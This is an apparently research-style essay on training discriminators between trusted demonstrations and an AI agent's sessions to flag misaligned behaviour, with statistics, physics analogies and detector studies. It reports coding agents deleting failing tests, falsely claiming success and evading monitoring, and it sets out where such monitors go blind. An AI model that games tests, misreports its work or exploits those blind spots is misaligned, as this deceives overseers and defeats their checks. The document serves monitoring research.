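# Learned discriminators between trusted and model behaviour as deployment monitors

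## What the monitor does and the terms needed to judge it

A discriminator is a classifier that estimates which of two sources a piece of data came from. In adversarial imitation, a way of teaching robots and simulated characters from recordings of an expert, the learner earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. Under the monitoring proposal, developers train a discriminator to tell the behaviour of a trusted source from that of an AI system. Once the system is in use, they run the discriminator on everything the system does and flag whatever scores as least like the trusted source.

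A monitor of this kind can rank an AI system's work for human review. The ranking is useful only if the trusted examples cover the tasks the system meets, the classifier's inputs include the part of the behaviour where harm would show, and the system is not shaping its behaviour to pass as trusted. Even then, the monitor does not by itself recognise misaligned behaviour (behaviour that works against what the developer or user intends), because its training data is labelled by who acted and not by whether the act was wrong.

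### From demonstrations to flags

The policy is the AI system being monitored, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that turns situations into actions or text. A session is one complete run of the policy on a task, including its inputs, actions and results. For a coding agent, a session might include one bug report, 40 commands and the output of each.

To build the monitor, developers first collect trusted demonstrations, which are recorded behaviour from a source they accept as safe, such as vetted engineers, an older model, or past sessions that auditors have checked. They then run the policy on the same tasks and record what it does. Matching the tasks is important. If the engineers worked only in Python and the policy only in Rust, a classifier could separate the two perfectly by recognising the programming language, and its score would carry no information about conduct.

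Next the developers label each recording by its origin and train the classifier on the labels. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes this step in adversarial imitation, which labels expert behaviour 1 and the learner's behaviour 0. The discriminator estimates the probability that the behaviour came from the expert, and training penalises it more heavily the further its estimate is from the true label. In Santana's illustration, an expert's run scores 0.9 and the learner's run 0.3. The learner then changes its policy until its runs score 0.7, and retraining the discriminator lowers their score to 0.5. Both keep improving until, ideally, the discriminator can no longer tell the learner from the expert. Imitation learning aims for this result, but a classifier that cannot separate the two sources is a poor monitor because it gives every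 session much the same score.

At deployment, the developers freeze the discriminator and use it to score live sessions. Research on monitors usually gives more suspicious sessions higher scores, so a session that the discriminator gives a 0.03 chance of being trusted has a suspicion score of 0.97. Sessions with suspicion scores above some cut-off go to a reviewer. Developers can also convert the discriminator's probability into a density ratio, which is how many times more likely the behaviour is under one source than under the other.

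The first reviewer need not be a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of the company's internal monitoring: probes that read a model's internal activations, a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people. A discriminator would most naturally be a candidate for a layer near the start of such a chain, where a score that takes little compute determines which sessions get more intensive review.

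### A coding agent with 100,000 sessions a day

Suppose a company runs a coding agent in 100,000 sessions a day, and in 10 of them the agent commits a serious misaligned act, such as tampering with the tests meant to check its work. The figures are invented, but both have some basis in real traffic.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, which builds tools for analysing AI behaviour. In one session, the user had asked for an update to a set of integration tests. The agent deleted a failing test, mentioned the deletion in its private reasoning, and then told the user it had converted the tests, with a green tick beside the claim. Zhang used language-model judges with detailed rubrics to count such cases, and labelled conduct "severe" only if it was flagrant or had significant consequences. In SWE-chat, a public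 collection, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling of success and 1.9% contained severe evasion of monitoring or review. In Transluce's own coding traffic, the figures were 0.1% and 0.0%.

The rate varies greatly with who is using the agent and for what. At the SWE-chat rate for monitor evasion, the company would have about 1,900 severe sessions a day. Ten a day, or one in 10,000, is closer to what OpenAI has seen internally. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, which is more than 100,000 a day. About 1,000 conversations raised an alert of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the agent, and no real conversation reached the highest level. These counts include only what the monitor caught, so the number of misaligned acts could be higher.

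### Provenance, anomaly and harm

People who discuss such monitors tend to conflate three questions about a session: whether the policy produced it, whether it is unusual, and whether it is harmful.

Whether the policy produced a piece of behaviour is a question of provenance, like whether a machine wrote a piece of text. Lecture slides from UC San Diego use a passage about the Dursleys' front door as an example of text that a human or a machine might have written, and list trained classifiers among the ways to tell which. A correct answer would establish who or what wrote the passage, but not whether anything was wrong with it. Adversarial imitation provides a procedure for training such classifiers and considerable experience with how it fails.

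In deployment, though, the company already knows that all 100,000 sessions came from the agent. A perfectly accurate discriminator would therefore give them all the same verdict, including the 10 harmful ones. The company hopes to use the variation in an imperfect discriminator's scores, assuming that sessions further from the trusted demonstrations are more likely to be harmful. Training does not guarantee this. If the agent writes longer code comments than the engineers do, comment length separates the two sources very well, and a harmless session with long comments can rank as more suspicious than one in which the agent quietly removed a test.

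A session is anomalous if it contains behaviour that is rare or absent in the trusted demonstrations, whether harmful or not. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs or behaviour unlike a reference set, offers ways to measure this without examples of the policy's misconduct. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) describes such a monitor for robots. It stores a compact statistical summary of what the camera showed during expert demonstrations and scores each new image by its distance from that summary. A spilled cup raises the score, but so can harmless events such as a fly landing on the table or a person walking past in the background. In a second stage, a model that handles both images and text therefore compares the suspicious image with a matching one from the demonstrations and uses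 a description of the task to decide whether the deviation threatens it. This stage removed many false alarms but introduced a few missed failures. The system resembles the proposal in using trusted demonstrations at deployment, but it has no discriminator because it never trains on the policy's behaviour.

Some anomaly detectors use a language model's internal features instead. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes detectors that use these features to flag cases unlike those in the model's training environment. The detectors discriminated well on only some tasks.

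The company cares about harm, and unusualness is at best a clue to it, though one with some value. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, on data from which they had removed certain kinds of failure. In one of their examples, every function call in the training data had succeeded. The assistant then met a call that failed and told the user that it had worked. The guard model passed the conversation as safe, while an out-of-distribution detector flagged it because the error message was unlike anything in the training data. Across seven kinds of unfamiliar failure, adding two such detectors modestly raised the share that the monitor caught, from 39% to 45%. Again, the detectors were not discriminators trained on provenance. In the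 function-call example, the detector also responded to the unusual situation rather than to the lie, and an honest report of the same error would have been nearly as unusual.

To test for false alarms, Feng and colleagues included a set of acceptable conversations in Swahili, a harmless departure from the training data. They suggest adding harmless anomalies to the training set as they turn up. The reverse problem, harmful behaviour that resembles the trusted demonstrations, is harder to fix. If the vetted engineers in those demonstrations often disabled unreliable tests to meet a deadline, an agent that disables a test to hide a bug will look ordinary to the monitor.

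The most demanding version of the harm question comes from AI control, which is research on staying safe even if a model is trying to cause harm. *Back to Basics* (2026) formalises the question with a reliable monitor, an agent that may be secretly pursuing a malicious side task, and a hidden label y that records whether it did (y = 1) or not (y = 0). Developers train a provenance discriminator without this label. They train it to answer the provenance question but use it to answer the harm question, so the case for the whole proposal depends on how well an answer to the first question also answers the second.

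### The measures

A suspicion score leads to action only through a threshold, the value above which the company sends a session to review. In *Back to Basics* the designer first fixes a tolerable rate of false alarms, α, then sets the threshold q on harmless sessions so as to respect it. Writing s for the suspicion score, the aim is to make

Pr(s > q | y = 1) as large as possible, subject to Pr(s > q | y = 0) ≤ α.

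The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Feng and colleagues, for instance, set their threshold so that only 1% of ordinary safe conversations scored above it.

One day at the company shows how the measures fit together. Say that the threshold is 0.95.

| Measure | What it counts | On this day |
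|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Harmful sessions among all sessions | 10 of 100,000, or 0.01% |
| Detection rate | Flagged sessions among harmful ones | 7 of 10, or 70% |
| False-positive rate | Flagged sessions among harmless ones | 1,000 of 99,990, or about 1% |
| Precision | Harmful sessions among flagged ones | 7 of 1,007, or about 0.7% |

A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate can have a precision below 1% if the base rate of the behaviour it detects is low enough. Readers of a published detection result therefore need to know which of these figures it reports.

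A monitor's false-positive rate also depends on which harmless sessions it is measured on. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) tested whether language models acting as monitors can distinguish reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the measured reward while failing the intended task, from honest failure. In one experiment, a monitor with 8 billion parameters flagged 39 of 113 sessions in which the agent had honestly succeeded (35%) and 77 of 162 in which it had honestly failed (48%), for a combined false-positive rate of 42%. Another version of the monitor flagged 26% of the successes and 30% of the failures. These monitors judged the sessions directly, without trusted demonstrations, but a discriminator could easily have the same problem, since clumsy, failed work may well be rare in a set of good demonstrations even though it is not misconduct.

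The last of the common measures, AUROC, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. At 0.9, a randomly chosen session with test tampering would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless session nine times in ten. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early experiment that, like the proposal, started from trusted behaviour. They gave each detector a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable though not the best possible. The detector then had to pick out problematic policies from a collection. In one traffic simulation, for example, a problematic policy kept the average speed high by stopping cars from joining the motorway. The detectors computed how far the unknown policy's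 choices lay from those the trusted policy would have made in the same situations. One detector reached an AUROC of 0.89 on a traffic task but 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, on a simulation of pandemic policy. Another scored 0.88 on the pandemic task and 0.57 on a different traffic task. All three reported detectors fell below 0.6 on at least one of the five tasks. The collections were small, with 10 to 23 policies each, and the detectors used a fixed distance formula, whereas the proposal would train a classifier. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that distance from trusted behaviour tracks harm equally well across tasks.

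Another drawback of AUROC is that it averages over the whole ranking, while the company's reviewers will open only the sessions ranked most suspicious. Two monitors with an AUROC of 0.9 can differ greatly in how many of the 10 harmful sessions they place among the first 1,000.

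## What a discriminator's score measures

With unlimited training data and a flexible enough classifier, a discriminator's score for a session depends only on how often the trusted source would produce that session and how often the policy would. Whether the session is harmful affects the score only through these two frequencies.

### From the training loss to the density ratio

Write T(x) for the probability that the trusted source produces session x, P(x) for the probability that the policy does, and D(x) for the discriminator's estimate that x came from the trusted source. Developers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, which charges −log D(x) for each trusted session and −log(1 − D(x)) for each policy session. Giving a trusted session a D of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and giving it 0.01 costs 4.6. With equal numbers of sessions from each source, the average loss is

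½ Σ [ −T(x) log D(x) − P(x) log(1 − D(x)) ], summed over all possible sessions x.

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) sets the minimisation as an exercise and supposes that D can take any value at one x without affecting its value elsewhere. Each term can then be minimised alone. Setting the derivative to zero gives T(x)/D(x) = P(x)/(1 − D(x)), and so

D(x) = T(x) / (T(x) + P(x)).

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) states in its first proposition that the optimal discriminator's score for a session x is D(x) = T(x)/(T(x) + P(x)), where T(x) and P(x) are the densities of x under the trusted source and the policy. The odds, D/(1 − D), therefore equal the density ratio T(x)/P(x). If a session has a D of 0.03, the policy produces it about 32 times as often as the trusted source (0.97/0.03). If the two sources behave identically, D is ½ everywhere, which is the equilibrium that adversarial training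 aims for. Training on twice as many policy sessions as trusted ones halves the odds for every session, which lowers the scores but doesn't change their ranking.

T and P describe only the aspects of behaviour that the classifier receives as input, and the feature map is the rule that selects them. If it keeps the agent's commands but drops its messages to the user, an honest session and a dishonest one with the same commands get the same score. *Towards anomaly detection searches for new physics signatures including Higgs bosons* (Cheng, Gonski and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss of information in particle physics. An earlier version of the paper's search compressed each collision with a network trained on data that contained very few electrons and muons. The network tended to ignore them, so the search became insensitive to new particles that would have shown up through them.

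### When a provenance label does the work of a harm label

Suppose the policy behaves exactly like the trusted source except in a small fraction π of sessions, where its behaviour follows some harmful distribution H. Then P = (1 − π)T + πH, and dividing by T gives

P(x)/T(x) = (1 − π) + π · H(x)/T(x).

As long as π is above zero, P/T rises exactly when H/T rises. Ranking sessions by P/T therefore puts them in the same order as ranking them by H/T, which is what an ideal classifier trained on harm labels would do. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, a threshold on H/T catches the largest possible share of harmful sessions at any given false-positive rate. The provenance classifier catches the same share using only provenance labels, without an estimate of how many sessions are harmful.

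This is the main theoretical argument for the proposal. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, proved it for any problem with a sample of normal cases and an unlabelled sample that mixes normal and new cases. They also showed that if a classifier lets through a slightly larger share of policy sessions than the best classifier does at the same false-positive rate, its detection rate can fall by 1/π times that difference. When π is one harmful session in 10,000, letting through one more policy session in 100,000 can lower the detection rate by ten percentage points.

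Particle physicists use the same result to look for unknown particles. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, allowed harmful cases (in their terms, signal) in both samples. If the policy's share is f₁, the trusted source's share is f₂, and L is the ratio of harmful to harmless density, the classifier learns

(f₁L + 1 − f₁) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂),

which rises with L whenever f₁ is larger than f₂. The trusted demonstrations can thus include some misconduct, provided the policy's sessions include more. If they include less, the ranking reverses. Where vetted engineers disable awkward tests more often than the agent does, the monitor will find the agent's cleanest sessions the most suspicious.

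The theorem also gives developers a reason to train on the policy's behaviour rather than just flag whatever is rare in the trusted data. Blanchard and colleagues show that flagging rare behaviour is optimal only if harmful cases are spread evenly over the range of normal behaviour. Suppose the engineers delete a failing test in 1% of sessions and the agent does so in 5%. A rarity detector rates those deletions less suspicious than any harmless quirk that appears in fewer than 1% of trusted sessions, whereas the density ratio reflects the fivefold increase. Rarity also depends on how a quantity is expressed. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela point out in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) that replacing a quantity with its square can turn a trough in the density into a peak. The ratio of two densities does not change, because both are multiplied by the same factor, which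 cancels.

Developers could easily lose this guarantee by accident. As Amram and colleagues note, the two rankings agree for single observations but not when ratios are multiplied across several observations. Suppose a monitor scores each command separately and multiplies the ratios over a session, and 1% of the policy's commands come from the harmful distribution. Session 1 has one command that is 100 times as common in the harmful distribution as in the trusted one, and another that never occurs in the harmful distribution. Session 2 has two commands that are each 10 times as common in the harmful distribution as in the trusted one. Multiplying the harm ratios gives 0 for session 1 and 100 for session 2, but multiplying the provenance ratios gives 1.97 and 1.19, which reverses the order. The theorem covers a classifier that scores the session as a whole.

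### How rare the harm can be

Some particle physics searches closely resemble the monitoring proposal. Physicists train a classifier to tell collision data from a reference sample of familiar physics, then use its score to select unusual collisions. One large difference is that collisions cannot adapt to the classifier.

In *Full-event anomaly detection for new physics searches at the Electron-Ion Collider*, Athanasakos, Grieninger and colleagues (2026) simulated a planned collider and hid a known fraction of events from a hypothetical particle among ordinary ones. They trained a classifier to distinguish this mixture from a reference sample of ordinary events, using 115,000 events per sample in each run. They matched the two samples on the mass at which the particle would appear, much as monitor developers would match the tasks. With hidden fractions below 0.1%, or 115 events, the classifier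 separated signal from background little better than chance. At 0.4%, or 460 events, its AUROC reached about 0.9. At 1%, selecting events by score raised the expected significance of the hidden particle from 0.97 to 10.44 standard deviations. The reference sample in these runs came from exactly the same simulation as the ordinary events in the mixture, so the results show how the method performs under ideal conditions.

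The coding company from the earlier example has one harmful session in 10,000, so 115,000 of its sessions would contain about 12. More data would help slowly, because in the finite-sample guarantee of Blanchard and colleagues, the error grows in proportion to 1/π and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of sessions. The company's harm is 40 times rarer than the physicists' 0.4%, so it would need 1,600 times the data, or 184 million sessions from each source. That is five years of the company's traffic and an impractical number of trusted demonstrations. This estimate is crude because it scales a worst-case bound from a single physics benchmark, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the practical conclusion. The outlook is much better at 1.9%, the rate of monitor evasion that Zhang found in SWE-chat, because 115,000 sessions would contain about 2,200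 cases.

Athanasakos and colleagues say the fraction at which learning starts depends on the number of training events and on how much information the classifier receives. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025), which applies three methods of this family, likewise reports that performance is typically worse with smaller samples and lower signal fractions.

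The theorem doesn't help if the policy's sample contains no harm. Amram and colleagues expect the classifier to learn some random difference between the samples in that case. Blanchard and colleagues suggest adding a small number of artificial anomalies to the unlabelled sample. These determine what the classifier learns when there are no real anomalies, and have little effect when real ones are common enough. The original method spreads the artificial anomalies evenly over the space of possible data, which makes little sense for coding sessions, but it allows other distributions, so a developer could add staged sessions of test tampering instead. The monitor would then depend partly on the developer's guess about what misconduct looks like, which the pure provenance approach was supposed to avoid.

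### When harmless behaviour differs too

The theorem assumes that the policy's harmless sessions follow the same distribution as the trusted ones. For a language model and a group of engineers, they almost certainly do not. Write G for the policy's harmless behaviour. The ratio becomes

P(x)/T(x) = (1 − π) · G(x)/T(x) + π · H(x)/T(x).

In the favourable case, the first term is the same for every session. Now it varies, and because π is tiny, the first term can easily outweigh the second.

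An invented world has four kinds of session. A and B are ordinary ways of doing the job. In N, the policy shows a harmless new habit, such as writing a long plan before editing any code. C is harmful.

| Session | Trusted share | Policy share | P/T | Suspicion score, 1 − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 0.7000 | 0.5000 | 0.71 | 0.417 |
| B (ordinary) | 0.2998 | 0.4490 | 1.5 | 0.600 |
| N (harmless, new) | 0.0001 | 0.0500 | 500 | 0.998 |
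| C (harmful) | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 10 | 0.909 |

The discriminator is ideal, so these scores are exactly what it was trained to produce and contain no estimation error. C is ten times as common under the policy as under the trusted source, but N is 500 times as common, so a threshold between 0.909 and 0.998 flags every N and no C. To catch C, the company must lower the threshold, and then it flags 5,100 of every 100,000 live sessions. Only 100 of those are harmful, so precision is about 2%. If reviewers can open only the 1,000 highest-scoring sessions, they will see only long plans.

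The monitor would still score well on two common measures. Its AUROC for harm is 0.95, because C outranks A and B, which together make up 95% of harmless live sessions. Its false-positive rate on the trusted demonstrations is also low, since the lower threshold flags only 2 sessions in 10,000. On live traffic, the same threshold flags 510 in 10,000, nearly all of them harmless.

The physicists Das, Finke and colleagues (2024) correct for this gap in *Accurate and robust methods for direct background estimation in resonant anomaly detection*. They choose a threshold that a fixed share ε of the reference sample passes. With a perfect reference, they would expect the same share of ordinary events in the data to pass. Because no reference is perfect, they multiply the expected number by 1 + δ and estimate δ separately, from simulations without signal or from neighbouring data where they expect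 little signal. In the four-behaviour world, 5% of live sessions are harmless and pass the lower threshold, compared with 0.02% of trusted ones, so 1 + δ is about 250. A monitor's developers would also need to estimate δ, by checking a sample of live sessions with some method other than the discriminator.

Even a slight mismatch can be enough when harm is rare. Athanasakos and colleagues write the ratio for a reference that is wrong by a relative amount δ(x) as

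(1 + π[H(x)/T(x) − 1]) / (1 + δ(x)),

with the symbols changed here to match the monitoring case. Put in one harmful session in 10,000 and a behaviour that is 100 times as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones. The top line comes to 1.0099. If the trusted data under-represent some innocent behaviour by 1%, that behaviour gets practically the same ratio.

The physicists tested the effect by replacing their exact reference with corrected events from a generative model trained on neighbouring mass ranges, using 15,000 training events per sample. The classifier still concentrated the signal usefully at the larger hidden fractions, though less well than with the exact reference, and at 0.1% the results varied widely between training runs. Generating more reference events reduces random fluctuation but not δ. A larger training sample can worsen the results because the classifier can then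 detect smaller differences between the two backgrounds. Amram and colleagues reach the same diagnosis from the training loss. When anomalies are rare, any difference between the backgrounds typically dominates the loss, so the network learns that difference instead.

Physicists can often use theory to choose a reference sample that is likely to match. Monitor developers have no such theory of how a harmless language model would behave, but they can repair particular mismatches as they find them. Once reviewers have established that long plans are harmless, for example, the developers can add sessions with long plans to the trusted data at the rate at which the policy produces them. The ratio for N then falls to about 1, and C moves to the top. Each repair requires someone to judge whether a behaviour is harmful, so it brings back some of the labelling that the theorem had made unnecessary.

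### How well the sources separate overall

Developers have labels for whether a session came from the policy or the trusted source, so they will be tempted to judge the discriminator by how well it tells the two apart. The total variation distance V limits how well it can do this. V is half the sum of |T(x) − P(x)| over all sessions x, and it equals the largest difference any flagging rule can achieve between the share of policy sessions it flags and the share of trusted sessions it flags. In the four-behaviour world, the rule with the largest difference flags B, N and C, which make up 50% of policy sessions and 30% of trusted ones, so V is 0.2.

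Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

AUROC ≤ ½ + V − V²/2.

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives a short derivation of the formula above. At every threshold, the share of policy sessions flagged is at most the share of trusted sessions flagged plus V, and it cannot exceed 1. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the policy share against the trusted share in a square with sides of length 1. Because of these limits, the curve cannot enter a triangle in the top left corner whose two short sides have length 1 − V. The area is therefore at most 1 − (1 − V)²/2, which multiplies out to the formula.

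When V is 0.2, the AUROC can be at most 0.68. Sadasivan and colleagues were pessimistic about detecting machine-written text because their estimates of V between GPT-2's output and web text fell as the model grew. Their conclusion does not carry over to monitoring, because the limit applies to identifying a session's source, not to identifying harm. In the four-behaviour example, the ideal discriminator has an AUROC of about 0.61 for telling policy sessions from trusted ones, and 0.95 for telling harmful sessions from harmless ones.

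The contrast is even sharper when the theorem's assumption holds. V then cannot exceed π, so with one harmful session in 10,000 no discriminator can reach a provenance AUROC above 0.5001, even if every harmful session is unlike anything in the trusted data and comes top of the ranking. Athanasakos and colleagues give the exact relation:

provenance AUROC = ½ + π × (harm AUROC − ½).

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 on harm would have an AUROC of 0.500045 on provenance. On any test set of realistic size, developers could not distinguish that score from the 0.5 expected of a classifier that had learned nothing.

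A high provenance AUROC should worry them more. An AUROC of 0.9 requires V to be at least 0.55, so at least 55% of the policy's behaviour comes from something other than the trusted distribution. If serious misconduct is rare, almost all of that difference is harmless, and the monitor is in the case where N outranks C.

Chakraborty and colleagues give another answer to the pessimism about text detection, which is to pool texts from the same author. Even when V is small for a single text, it approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of pooled texts grows. Pooling helps determine whether a social media account is a bot, but it cannot pick out the 10 bad sessions a day that the coding company needs to find.

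Pooled scores can support a claim about the traffic as a whole. Blanchard and colleagues derive a lower limit on the share of policy data that normal behaviour cannot account for. The limit is the flag rate on policy data minus the flag rate on trusted data, all divided by one minus the trusted rate. Flagging B, N and C gives 0.2/0.7, or 29%. Only 0.1% of the policy's sessions are harmful, so the figure measures novelty and is a poor guide to danger. Blanchard and colleagues also prove that no useful upper limit exists without further assumptions, because the new cases might resemble normal ones arbitrarily closely. Low scores across a whole day's traffic therefore cannot establish that the day was free of harm.

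### Where the estimate is poor

We have mostly assumed an ideal discriminator so far. A real one estimates the density ratio from limited samples, and its estimates are least accurate where the two sources barely overlap.

When two distributions are far apart, a classifier can tell them apart almost perfectly and still estimate their density ratio badly, because even a poor estimate puts nearly every case on the correct side. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In a toy problem with one adjustable parameter and 10,000 samples, their estimate was far from the truth, and exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly. They saw the problem whenever the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio, exceeded about 20 nats (natural-log units), which corresponds to a ratio of roughly 500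 million.

Long sessions would easily cross that line. If the policy and the engineers differ by only 0.01 nats per token (a word or part of a word), the difference over a 5,000-token transcript is 50 nats. The discriminator would then give almost every live session a suspicion score near 1, and its ranking of those sessions would be unreliable. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows how this can happen with two bell curves. If the samples drawn from them happen not to overlap, training can push the classifier's weight towards infinity, although the correct value is modest and finite.

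Rhodes and colleagues address this by building a chain of intermediate datasets between the two sources, estimating the ratio for each neighbouring pair and multiplying the results. The method worked well on their problems, none of which involved agent behaviour. For data such as text, they create the intermediate cases by swapping parts of one example into another. It is hard to see what a classifier would learn from a session that splices an engineer's commands with an agent's.

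The training loss does not directly constrain the score for behaviour absent from both samples, and the proof in *Generative Adversarial Networks* leaves the optimal discriminator undefined there. A form of sabotage that first appears after deployment could therefore get any score, depending on how the network extrapolates. If the policy's sample contains one session with such sabotage and the trusted sample contains none, the correct ratio may be infinite, but Amram and colleagues caution that a classifier may have difficulty learning this from a single case.

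Small counts also distort the scores of behaviour that both sources produce. With 10,000 sessions from each source in the four-behaviour world, the policy's sample will contain about 10 cases of C, and the trusted sample will contain one on average, with a 37% chance of none. If the policy's sample has 10 cases, the ratio estimated by simple counting is infinite if the trusted sample has none, 10 if it has one, and 5 if it has two.

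Now split some of the ordinary work into 1,000 harmless behaviours, each making up one session in 10,000 under both sources. By chance, about 230 of them will appear in the policy's sample but not in the trusted one, and simple counting gives each of these an infinite ratio. A common correction, adding one imaginary session to each count, leaves only one or two of them above C. But C makes up one session in 1,000 here. At the coding company's rate of one in 10,000, the policy's sample would contain one harmful session on average, and C's count would look like those of the harmless behaviours.

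## Choosing the trusted examples

Ideal trusted demonstrations would match the policy's harmless behaviour in every respect and contain none of its misconduct. In the notation above, T would equal G, and only harm could raise the ratio P/T. Developers can realistically get demonstrations from people, an older or smaller model, or past sessions of the policy that auditors have checked. Human demonstrations have the most harmless differences from the policy's behaviour. The policy's own past sessions have the fewest, but they are the most likely to contain the misconduct that the monitor should find.

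### How easily style reveals the source

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, measured how much language models' harmless replies differ. They gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier to name the model behind each reply, using 10,000 replies per model for training and 1,000 for testing. They compared five chat models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), as well as more closely related models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

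| What the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models from different companies | 97.1% | 20% |
| One model before and after training to follow instructions | 96.8% | 50% |
| Four sizes of one model family | 59.8% | 25% |
| The two most similar sizes in that family | 63.1% | 50% |
| One model under two sampling settings (rules for picking each next word) | 50.0% to 59.6% | 50% |

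To find out what the classifier relied on, Sun and colleagues removed information from the replies and retrained it. After they removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words, accuracy on the five chat models was still 88.9%. It was 91.4% after another model had paraphrased every reply, and 91.8% after translation into Chinese. Only one-paragraph summaries reduced accuracy sharply, to 58.1%. Models without instruction training were harder to identify, and paraphrasing cut accuracy on those from 87.3% to 71.7%.

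These accuracies set a lower limit on the total variation distance V. With equal numbers from two sources, no classifier can exceed an accuracy of (1 + V)/2, so an accuracy of 96.8% implies that V is at least 0.94. For the two most similar sizes, V is at least 0.26. At the coding company, harm can contribute at most 0.0001 to V. A discriminator can therefore succeed at its training task from style alone. The classifier also learned style quickly, reaching 40.3% with as few as 10 training samples on a four-way task where guessing gives 25%.

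Sun and colleagues studied chat replies. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) is closer to the coding company's case because it compares pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project with a description attached. The data contained 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents and 6,618 labelled as human. A classifier separated human from agent work with an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). Using only the title and description gave 0.85, and using only the code gave 0.65. The code score may be too low, because the classifier read only the first 4,000 characters of added code, through an encoder not tuned for the task.

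The company could therefore remove much of the stylistic difference by showing the discriminator only code and commands. But the monitor would then miss lies to the user, such as the false report that tests had been converted in the session Zhang described.

### Human demonstrations

Detectors of machine-written text are the longest-running example of a classifier with a human reference set. These provenance discriminators are in daily use, but their users want to know who or what wrote a text, so they don't have to infer harm from provenance.

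Distinguishing machine text from human text can be easy. McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024), in *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, counted short sequences of letters, words and parts of speech and trained a standard decision-tree classifier on the counts. The classifier reached F1 scores between 0.95 and 0.99 on four public datasets. Changing the subject matter had little effect on its performance, but it caught a significantly smaller share of machine text from models absent from its training data. Developers should expect a similar drop in a monitor's detection rate when they update the policy.

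Recent false-positive rates, the share of human texts that a detector labels as machine-written, range from near 0% to 100%. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT could have helped write them. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. These figures count only essays labelled as mainly AI-written. Including those labelled "mixed" raises Pangram's rate to between 6% and 12%, depending on the year.

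In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors, with their default settings, on academic papers written by non-native English speakers between 2018 and 2022. One detector flagged practically none of the papers and another flagged all of them. In a much-cited result from 2023, seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native speakers, but Schnell (2026) cautions in *Who Wrote This?* that this figure may not hold for current systems. Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher flagging rate for international applicants.

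Even the best of these numbers would mislead a monitor's developers, because the model produces every session at deployment. A detector with Pangram's 0.3% and a high detection rate would flag nearly all of the company's 100,000 daily sessions.

Human demonstrations are expensive to commission. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed et al., 2019) used 100 demonstrations for each robot task, which people recorded by steering the arm with a hand controller. A discriminator for coding sessions would need far more. At half an hour each, 10,000 sessions would take 5,000 hours of skilled work, or about three years for one engineer.

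Existing records are cheaper, but AI now produces some of the work they attribute to humans. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme had forbidden the use of AI. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI authorship, such as a line naming the tool, in 5% of the pull requests labelled as human. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran GPTZero and Pangram on research abstracts. The detectors flagged none from 2013 to 2015, but 8.9% and 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Nobody recorded which of the later authors had used AI, so the flags could be errors or correct detections. Even light use of AI can trigger a flag. When Karr and colleagues had a language model polish the abstracts, the detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of the results. An engineer who lets an AI tidy up commit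 messages (the notes attached to saved changes) may likewise produce demonstrations that look like the policy's work.

The damage depends on whose work gets in. Suppose a share c of the trusted sessions really came from the policy, and write r for the true ratio P/T. The discriminator then learns

r / (1 − c + c·r),

which still rises with r but can never exceed 1/c. In the four-behaviour world, a c of 5% lowers the ratio for the harmless long plans from 500 to 19 and the ratio for the harmful sessions from 10 to 6.9. The ranking survives, but the gaps shrink, so chance differences between samples can more easily upset it. At 29%, the share of 2025 essays that GPTZero flagged, no ratio could exceed 3.4. If the sessions came from some other agent, even the ranking can change, because habits that the two agents share will look more human than they are.

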